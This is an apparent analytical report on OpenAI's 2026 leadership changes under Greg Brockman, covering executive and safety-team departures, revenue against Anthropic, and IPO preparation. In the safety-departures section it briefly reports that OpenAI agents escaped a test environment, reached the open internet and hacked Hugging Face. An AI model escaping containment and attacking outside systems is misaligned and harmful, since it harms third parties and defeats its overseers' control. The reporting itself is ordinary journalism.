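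The advertising business also shares an admin console with the enterprise side. Since August, companies have been able to manage their employees' access to ChatGPT advertising accounts from the console that controls ChatGPT and, since September, the API. In late September, OpenAI added a setting for whether other applications could access those advertising accounts, and left it off by default while administrators tried it out.

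Alexander still had the consumer job in August, when Hinchliffe counted Alexander among the rising women one level below OpenAI's top executives. She also named Joy Jiao, whom Brockman had recently promoted to head of life sciences, so at least one leader outside Alexander's division now works on medicine too. Nothing since August suggests that Alexander has left, but the evidence that Alexander still had the job in December is as indirect as the evidence for Turley. Alexander appears to have made no public statement about the job since May, and it isn't known whether Alexander wanted Health in ChatGPT to reach more people before OpenAI had fixed the crisis alerts.

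## Departures and Brockman's growing control from July 2026

On Thursday 9 July, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, Simo told staff that she would not return to her old job and would instead advise the company part-time because of her chronic illness. According to PYMNTS, CNBC reported that OpenAI had no plans to replace her, and it called Brockman the "new second-in-command".

Bloomberg, citing Simo's memo to staff, reported that Brockman would share her duties with Friar and Kwon. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported that Brockman would also take on go-to-market strategy, which usually means how a company prices, markets and sells its products. He had not had that responsibility as Simo's stand-in. In April OpenAI had given the business half of her work to Friar, Kwon and Dresser, and Brockman now had part of that half too.

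Forlini wrote that by early August Simo had given her first interview since leaving, about her startup ChronicleBio, which analyses blood samples from people with chronic diseases.

### Exits and hires from July to December

OpenAI's sales leadership changed almost completely over the summer. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, left in June, five months after returning to the company. Lightcap announced his exit on 11 August. He had been chief financial officer until 2022 and then chief operating officer until April. By his own account, he created the first versions of several teams, including legal, personnel and partnerships. Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, judged his departure the most significant of the year. Lightcap said he wanted to "start something new" but was "not going far".

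Dresser's exit after eight months as chief revenue officer became public the same week. The Verge reported that she wrote to her team that she was leaving to "pursue other opportunities". The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that Brockman phoned her in August to tell her that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end. The two accounts are compatible, since departing executives seldom write that they were forced out.

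Her replacement, Dali Rajic, started on 24 August. Rajic had been president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cybersecurity company that Google had recently bought. Before that, Rajic held the same two posts at Zscaler, another security company. OpenAI also brought in Chad Peets and RPT Partners to help build the sales organisation. Rajic's first major hire was McCarthy, who had worked for Rajic at the software company AppDynamics and took a newly created post. Rajic also recruited two sales executives from the data company Snowflake, according to a source who spoke to Forlini.

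In November Brockman took on responsibility for communications. OpenAI announced on 3 November that Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, would become its chief corporate affairs officer and report to him. Constantin (2026), in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’: Jill Hazelbaker joins OpenAI*, wrote that she would start in early December and had turned the job down in the spring. Her job covers communications, the corporate brand, social media and partnerships. OpenAI had had no chief communications officer since January, and Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, had been running the communications team. OpenAI also appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, that week.

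### What changed for Sottiaux, Turley and Alexander

In May OpenAI still expected Simo back, so all three had to consider that she might later change their divisions or put herself between them and Brockman. After 9 July they could treat the arrangement as settled, with only Brockman and Altman above them.

Turley's position changed most. Within three months of his move to enterprise products, Zoph, Lightcap and Dresser, who had all been involved in selling to companies, had left or announced that they were leaving. Turley now had to work with Rajic, who was building a new sales team, but Brockman was responsible for both the products and the strategy for selling them. If Rajic's staff promised a bank a feature that Turley's staff did not want to build, Brockman could decide whether to build it. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whom Rajic reports to, but Brockman had delivered the news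 to Dresser and spoke for the company about her successor.

The same change is less obviously helpful to Alexander, because responsibility for go-to-market strategy gave Brockman more reason to side with Raji's advertising business if it clashed with the consumer products.

Hayden Field expected Brockman to have trouble keeping all these groups happy. In the interview on The Verge's podcast, Field said that consumer, enterprise, health and finance teams handle data very differently, and that OpenAI has limited money and computing power to divide among them. Research teams complain that they get too little computing power, and product teams say they need all of it. This competition is likely to affect Sottiaux's division most, because its agents need so much computing power.

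Brockman's time is limited too. He told reporters in July that he had turned from computing and models to what he called the "compute-powered economy". A source told Axios (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*) that he was meeting more customers and teams than ever, and called him "a founder in founder mode". In Silicon Valley, "founder mode" means that a founder gets involved in the details instead of leaving them to managers.

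He also presented products from the divisions below him. On 23 July, when OpenAI added voice control to the ChatGPT desktop app, he told journalists that clicking and typing were a passing phase. He was the main presenter of the GPT-6 Astra launch on 3 September. The same day, he was due to announce wider access to OpenAI's tools for critical infrastructure and the public sector to roughly 300 security leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026). The May memo had given "critical industries" to Turley. Brockman's appearances help explain why the public heard so little from Turley, but they don't show that Brockman had taken the work away from him, since presidents often make big announcements.

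### Why so many people left

In August, Axios reported that the exits had more to do with strategy than with the usual competition for AI talent. One source said Brockman was building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic among business customers. Another described the departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

The people Field spoke to, who study how technology companies go public, were less comfortable. They said some change at the top is normal before an IPO, for instance because a company may want to save on salaries by not replacing people who leave. But they found it unusual for so many senior executives to leave so quickly, because companies know how bad that looks to investors.

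The second Axios source's explanation fits some of the exits much better than others. It fits Dresser's best, if The Information is right about the phone call, although eight months is a short time for an exit to become "long overdue". It doesn't explain Simo's exit, which followed months of medical leave. Lightcap had given up the operating job in April and described leaving as his own choice. Field's sources could describe what was unusual but had no special knowledge of why each person left.

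Money may also have played a part. Field suggested that some executives were cashing out. OpenAI had recently bought back shares from employees, and two former employees told Forlini that many people had made about $10 million each. Someone who has already sold that much stock has less reason to wait for the IPO.

Brockman gave his own explanation on CNBC in the summer, calling OpenAI "a very resilient organization" that had gone through several eras with different leaders, with him and Altman as the constants. Field thought this was mostly something Brockman had to say. Teams whose bosses keep changing tend to get less done, and people with long experience, such as Lightcap, were leaving along with recent arrivals. But Field accepted that Altman and Brockman were the two people whose departure would matter most.

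Brockman's history with Altman supports that part of his answer. Brockman dropped out of college in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe, where he became chief technology officer, and left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, Brockman resigned in protest, and both men returned after hundreds of employees threatened to leave. Field believes this convinced Altman he could trust Brockman with more power. Giving Brockman more power also suits Altman, who prefers long-term questions to daily management. Asked whether Brockman might be chief executive of a publicly traded OpenAI in two years, Field thought it possible but doubted Altman would give up the title easily.

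In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published on 4 September, Brockman told Thompson (2026) that being great at writing code is not enough without a great team, and that much of his career had been about shaping a culture that delivers results. He was talking about his school days, not the exits, but his remarks suggest that he regards choosing the people around him as a central part of his job. Thompson also pressed him on whether OpenAI had taken security seriously enough that summer.

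His growing power had limits. Brockman and his wife, Anna, had donated $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections). Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees challenged Lehane about OpenAI's links to the fund at a tense meeting in May. On 1 June the company published a post distancing itself from the fund. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the staff pressure on Brockman. He had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. Field expected this to help OpenAI in Washington and hurt Brockman among the staff. Altman had said the donation was personal, but that is harder to maintain when Brockman runs the company day to day.

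### Departures from safety posts

OpenAI also lost four people from senior safety and ethics work in July and August.

| Person | Post | Departure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, formerly head of mission alignment | Told colleagues in early July, after nine years of safety research |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems since 2024 | Told staff the same week |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Had led AI safety teams | Left in July |
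| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | Left after less than a year; the Financial Times reported it on 10 August |

Heidecke's exit followed a reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* in the newsletter aidatumpoint. Safety is therefore part of OpenAI's research side, which Altman had kept under himself when he hired Simo, rather than part of Brockman's product organisation.

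Chen argued that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff involved earlier, during model development. Critics quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. OpenAI had broken up several safety teams before. It dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, then disbanded Achiam's mission alignment team in February 2026 and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

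A few weeks after Heidecke's exit, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The models had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. Then the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain (Engadget, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved to other work at OpenAI.

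Both sides agree that separate people now handle separate risks, so the dispute is partly about whether to call those people a team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that this could put risk analysis closer to the engineers, but raised the concern that nobody would assess the risks as a whole. Some evidence suggests that the new structure can still stop a product. In early August OpenAI slowed work on a model whose hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, and in September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, with Jain explaining the test results.

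OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. They said the company had punished them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied being the source of a leak and said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI.

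David Robinson, who says he led the writing of safety reports for major launches, resigned around the same time. He wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

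The reports on the July and August exits don't name Sottiaux, Turley or Alexander, or attribute any departures to their divisions. Chen said safety staff should help shape "product, and launch decisions", but he didn't say how they would work with the product leaders. The Next Web wrote that risk decisions were now made inside "the teams shipping the product". OpenAI later said the people concerned were research leaders under Jain.

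The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about weak security. The executives answered that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees sent the emails months before the models went rogue, so the emails may predate the product divisions.

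## What the division of work shows about OpenAI's priorities

Brockman moved Turley, the head of ChatGPT, to enterprise products in May 2026, and the new organisation chart fits two opposite explanations. OpenAI may have decided that companies were now its most important customers and assigned its best-known product manager to them. Or Brockman may have lost confidence in Turley after the revolt over GPT-4o and the failure of ChatGPT's agent mode, and moved him further from the main product.

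Brockman might also have divided the work this way without having a strong opinion of Turley. ChatGPT and Codex were becoming one product, so either Turley or Sottiaux had to give up the one he ran. This seems the most likely explanation, because Brockman was building the joint product from Codex. Enterprise was also a big enough job to offer someone who had just lost ChatGPT.

An organisation chart is good evidence of which products a company wants to combine, but much worse evidence of which ones matter most. A row of four boxes doesn't show how many engineers or chips each leader controls, and executives often design jobs around the people they have. Reporters, analysts and Brockman himself have nonetheless drawn quite different conclusions about OpenAI's priorities from its chart.

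### Agents before chat

Brockman made the case for agents in his May memo, and he gave the core division to the head of Codex. By late August, eWeek was describing OpenAI as consolidating its products around Codex, ChatGPT Work and Astra, a list that did not include ordinary chat.

The revenue figures give this view some support. OpenAI took in nearly $6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with a boost from Codex, according to The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*. So Codex was already bringing in significant revenue when Brockman promoted Sottiaux. At a staff meeting in July, Friar and board chair Bret Taylor credited the company's momentum to the GPT-5.6 models, ChatGPT Work and Codex, Quartz (2026) reported. Taylor conceded that OpenAI had been catching up in coding, but he was encouraged by customers who "went deep on Claude Code, ended up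 with a very high bill" and then looked for an alternative.

Chat looks far more important than Codex by number of users. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in July. ChatGPT had close to 1 billion on 28 July, according to The Information, and OpenAI put the number at 1.2 billion in December.

This comparison exaggerates the commercial importance of chat, because most of those people pay nothing. OpenAI had 100 million paying subscribers in December, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. That is about one user in twelve. A programmer who keeps several agents running all day is worth much more to OpenAI than someone on the free plan who asks ChatGPT for a recipe.

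ChatGPT had also grown more slowly than planned. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but did so about seven months late. In May, still short of that target, it had good reason to want a second source of growth. The number of users then rose quickly over the summer, and by late September Sottiaux put it at about 1.2 billion. The figure was the same in December, but it was rounded to the nearest hundred million, so ChatGPT may still have grown a lot in between.

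The better objection to "agents before chat" is that OpenAI needs chat to sell agents, which is why it put Work inside ChatGPT. The phrase is a fair description of what OpenAI's engineers are building, but that doesn't mean OpenAI can neglect chat, since most people will first use an agent there.

### Companies before individuals

AI Magazine's *Inside OpenAI's Pivot from Chat to Enterprise Software* describes OpenAI as "aggressively shifting its focus away from consumers" to win the market for business software. Hayden Field similarly said in the August interview with The Verge that OpenAI's message earlier in the year was "enterprise and coding", because the company had to make money and compete with Anthropic.

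OpenAI's revenue moved sharply towards companies. In April OpenAI expected them to supply as much revenue as consumers by the end of the year, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI pitches a new phase for business AI*. On 14 August, months ahead of that forecast, Friar told shareholders that enterprise revenue had passed consumer revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. "We entered the year at 60-40", she said, meaning 60% from consumers.

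July seems to have been the decisive month. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 20% from June, and the enterprise portion rose 32%, according to Yang (杨), in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*. The Next Web described the 32% as a rise in business customers, but Yang's version makes more sense because Friar was explaining the revenue. OpenAI later said that enterprise revenue had doubled over the third quarter.

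Part of this growth came from price. Friar said that companies had stopped "tokenmaxxing", or letting staff run up AI bills without asking what they got for the money, and now compared the cost of results. OpenAI had cut prices across its models, and she said the newest one was 54% more efficient at coding tasks for agents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an issue of an AI business newsletter, cites Financial Times reporting that GPT-5.6, which cost far less than Anthropic's Fable 5, had raised OpenAI's annualized revenue by 35% in about half a quarter. Price cuts can win customers without a reorganisation, so the summer's growth is weak evidence that this one worked.

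Anthropic was still ahead of OpenAI in revenue. It disclosed annualized revenue of $47 billion in May and had reached about $65 billion by July, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $40 billion in mid-August and almost $50 billion in September, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, citing Reuters. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

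However, the two companies count revenue differently. If a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that several outlets, including Axios, reported in September that OpenAI was nearing $70 billion in annualized revenue because investors had received a figure that followed Anthropic's method.

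That makes the gap much smaller than it first appears. OpenAI's September figure was roughly equal to Anthropic's July figure when both are counted Anthropic's way. Anthropic kept growing after July, so it was probably ahead by a few months of growth.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Source of the latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | More than 900 million (spring 2026) | 1.2 billion (December) | 凤凰网科技 |
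| Codex's weekly users | More than 5 million (early June) | More than 5 million (July) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's business customers | About half as many (August 2025) | More than 2 million (August 2026) | OpenAI |
| Companies' share of OpenAI's revenue | 40% (January) | More than half (August) | The Next Web |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | More than $25 billion (April) | About $50 billion (end of November) | Forlini |
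| Anthropic's annualized revenue | $47 billion (May) | About $65 billion (July) | Mills |

None of this shows that OpenAI turned away from individuals, since its consumer business was reportedly still growing fast. Axios's sources told Mills that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in the whole of 2025. They said total annualized revenue grew by more than 70% over the quarter and business revenue by more than 100%. If business customers supplied just under half of the total at the start of July, those rates would put their share at about 56% at the end of September, and consumer revenue would still have grown by around 40% in three months. This estimate is rough, because the percentages come from the same sources as the $70 billion figure.

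The split between consumers and business users is also less clear than the percentages suggest. A programmer who pays for a personal subscription and uses Codex at work could count as either.

Brockman never accepted the description, and in his May memo he still wanted to win with both companies and individuals. A president could be expected to say so, but his position is consistent with the revenue figures. Companies became the faster-growing half of OpenAI's business in 2026, and Brockman gave companies and individuals a division each.

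### Preparing to sell shares

Field said the IPO was "absolutely behind a ton of these changes". From the start, The Decoder had linked the May reorganisation to a possible IPO, reporting that OpenAI wanted a simpler range of products first. Parekh, who develops this explanation furthest, thinks OpenAI is turning from a research laboratory with celebrity executives into an ordinary company with one person in charge of operations.

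The timing is consistent with this. In early April, Bloomberg said a listing was possible within the year. Parekh writes that Simo stepped down in July, a few weeks after OpenAI filed for its IPO, so the company was probably preparing the filing around the time Brockman wrote his May memo. In August, executives told shareholders that they could not discuss the date because the filing was confidential. Friar reportedly told staff that month to expect a listing in 2027 or earlier. By December, the plan was to list in 2027.

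The IPO explanation fits almost any reorganisation. Investors like a simple product range and a clear chain of command, but OpenAI could have given them both by putting Turley in charge of the merged ChatGPT and Sottiaux in charge of something else. Brockman's technical argument about sharing one harness can explain why he chose the head of Codex. The IPO can't, though it might explain why he reorganised in 2026.

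Brockman's next big memo, on Thursday 3 December, is better evidence about the IPO than the May memo. According to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), he told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as OpenAI's most important metric. Discounting means counting future money as worth less than money today. At a rate of 10% a year, $110 expected a year from now would count as $100 today. The method favours projects that earn money soon, especially at higher rates.

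Brockman explained that OpenAI was going to become a public company and would face more scrutiny of its business figures. He wrote that staff should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and that most projects should aim for results within about six months, because two years is "an eternity in AI". He called weekly users a proxy metric that needs "a second step to turn into revenue".

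If weekly users were the leading metric until December, then revenue was not the leading metric in May. This counts against the idea that the reorganisation was mainly about the IPO. It also counts against the idea that the reorganisation put business customers first, since weekly users are mostly consumers. But an official metric doesn't capture all of a company's priorities. Simo had been telling staff since March to concentrate on productivity at work, and they could see Anthropic's revenue without a new metric.

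By December OpenAI badly needed the money. On the day of the memo, the Wall Street Journal reported that annualized revenue had been flat for two months and was about 20% below the company's target. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that insiders said customers had not increased their spending. The Journal also attributed the flat revenue to GPT-6.2's poor reception. According to Forlini, one early tester "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, but was very impressed by how well GPT-6.2 operates a computer.

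The slowdown followed OpenAI's best quarter of the year. Revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, after growing 18% in the second, according to 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). Four quarters at that level would total $40 billion, so the annualized figure of $50 billion depends on sales staying as high as they were at the end of the quarter. Landymore writes that OpenAI adds its active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use over a year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Two flat months after such a quarter could be a pause, but the timing was bad because OpenAI hoped to go public within about a year.

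Anthropic went public in November and raised $81 billion, and by 4 December its shares were trading 45% above the offer price. OpenAI was meanwhile struggling to complete a private funding round of $20 billion. This contrast may be the strongest argument for taking OpenAI's own IPO seriously as a motive now, even if it was only one of several in May.

### What Anthropic doesn't have

Field reported in August that OpenAI had started to get different advice over the summer. It was being told to do more than chase Anthropic, since investors would have little reason to buy shares in a copy that lagged behind. A lawyer told Field that OpenAI needed hardware and consumer products to succeed with the public and investors, and thought Brockman's experience would help. That view of Brockman was generous, since he specializes in infrastructure. Parekh expected OpenAI to focus on enterprise and coding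 first, then on consumer products and hardware.

The brand is the best argument for this view. Field compared ChatGPT to Kleenex because people say they will "ask ChatGPT" when they mean any AI. Anthropic has no comparable brand among ordinary consumers. OpenAI also sells advertising, which was approaching $1 billion in annualized revenue by mid-August, six months after the first tests, according to The Next Web.

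Advertising revenue of a billion dollars a year is impressive for a new business, but it was only 2.5% of the $40 billion OpenAI was then making. That is about a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. Even ten times as much would have been less than OpenAI earned from business customers in August.

Google is the obvious obstacle because it already has the kind of advertising business OpenAI would like. Altman said in a summer interview that Peter Thiel, an early Facebook investor, had urged him to copy Google's empty text box, where people can type anything. Field's interviewer doubted that OpenAI could do that without overtaking Google entirely. Gemini had been gaining on ChatGPT in web traffic before the reorganisation. Forlini reported that Google was also gaining among developers in December, when its Neon model was taking market share on OpenRouter, a service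 that offers developers models from many companies.

Field was also sceptical about hardware. Many companies have failed with AI devices, and a visible device could embarrass its owner when plenty of people dislike AI. OpenAI has the designer Jony Ive and, according to The Information, more than 400 former Apple employees. That is a large commitment, though some of them may work on software. Apple is suing OpenAI, and in July accused some of the former employees of stealing trade secrets.

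By autumn, OpenAI's plans for Dots showed its renewed interest in consumers, but its emphasis had started to shift again. By November, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* had reported on the new priority, a business whose customers are mostly companies and governments. When OpenAI defended its sales figures in December, it mentioned enterprise revenue, advertising and cybersecurity. It didn't mention hardware, and consumers figured only as the audience for advertising.

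Even so, OpenAI didn't abandon its consumer business in the December memo. It still planned to increase its weekly users, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. ChatGPT distinguishes OpenAI from Anthropic, and it would be strange to give that up just before asking the public to buy shares. But that difference is hard to earn money from, and Brockman has now told staff to judge their projects by how much money they make.

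### Computing power, staff and budgets

The best evidence for choosing among these explanations would be how OpenAI divides its computing power among Sottiaux, Turley, Alexander and Raji. There are no public figures for this, or for each division's headcount or budget. An IPO prospectus may eventually show revenue from companies and consumers separately, but it is unlikely to show how much computing power each leader gets.

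The totals at least show how expensive the choices are. The Information reported that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at this rate if most of it is cash. Landymore put the operating loss for the third quarter at $13.5 billion. In April OpenAI had expected to lose $14 billion in the whole year, although the two figures may not measure losses in the same way. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, quotes the Journal's judgement that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

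Brockman's December memo also gave a rule for using computing power. He wrote that OpenAI's revenue depends partly on efficiency, because the less computing power it wastes, "the more we can put compute to revenue-generating purposes" (English wording from Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). He made exceptions for some long-term work, such as using AI to develop drugs. He also promised to keep OpenAI's general reasoning models among the best in the industry, and expected them to be the main foundation of its revenue for the next two years.

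The rule would affect the product leaders very differently. Turley can point to a bank that will sign a contract this spring if it gets a particular control, and Raji can measure what a new kind of advertisement earns within weeks. Sottiaux's agents use the most computing power, but they are also what companies are paying for. Alexander has the hardest case to make, because a health service may need years to earn people's trust, and the safest use of its computing power might be extra checks that bring in no revenue.
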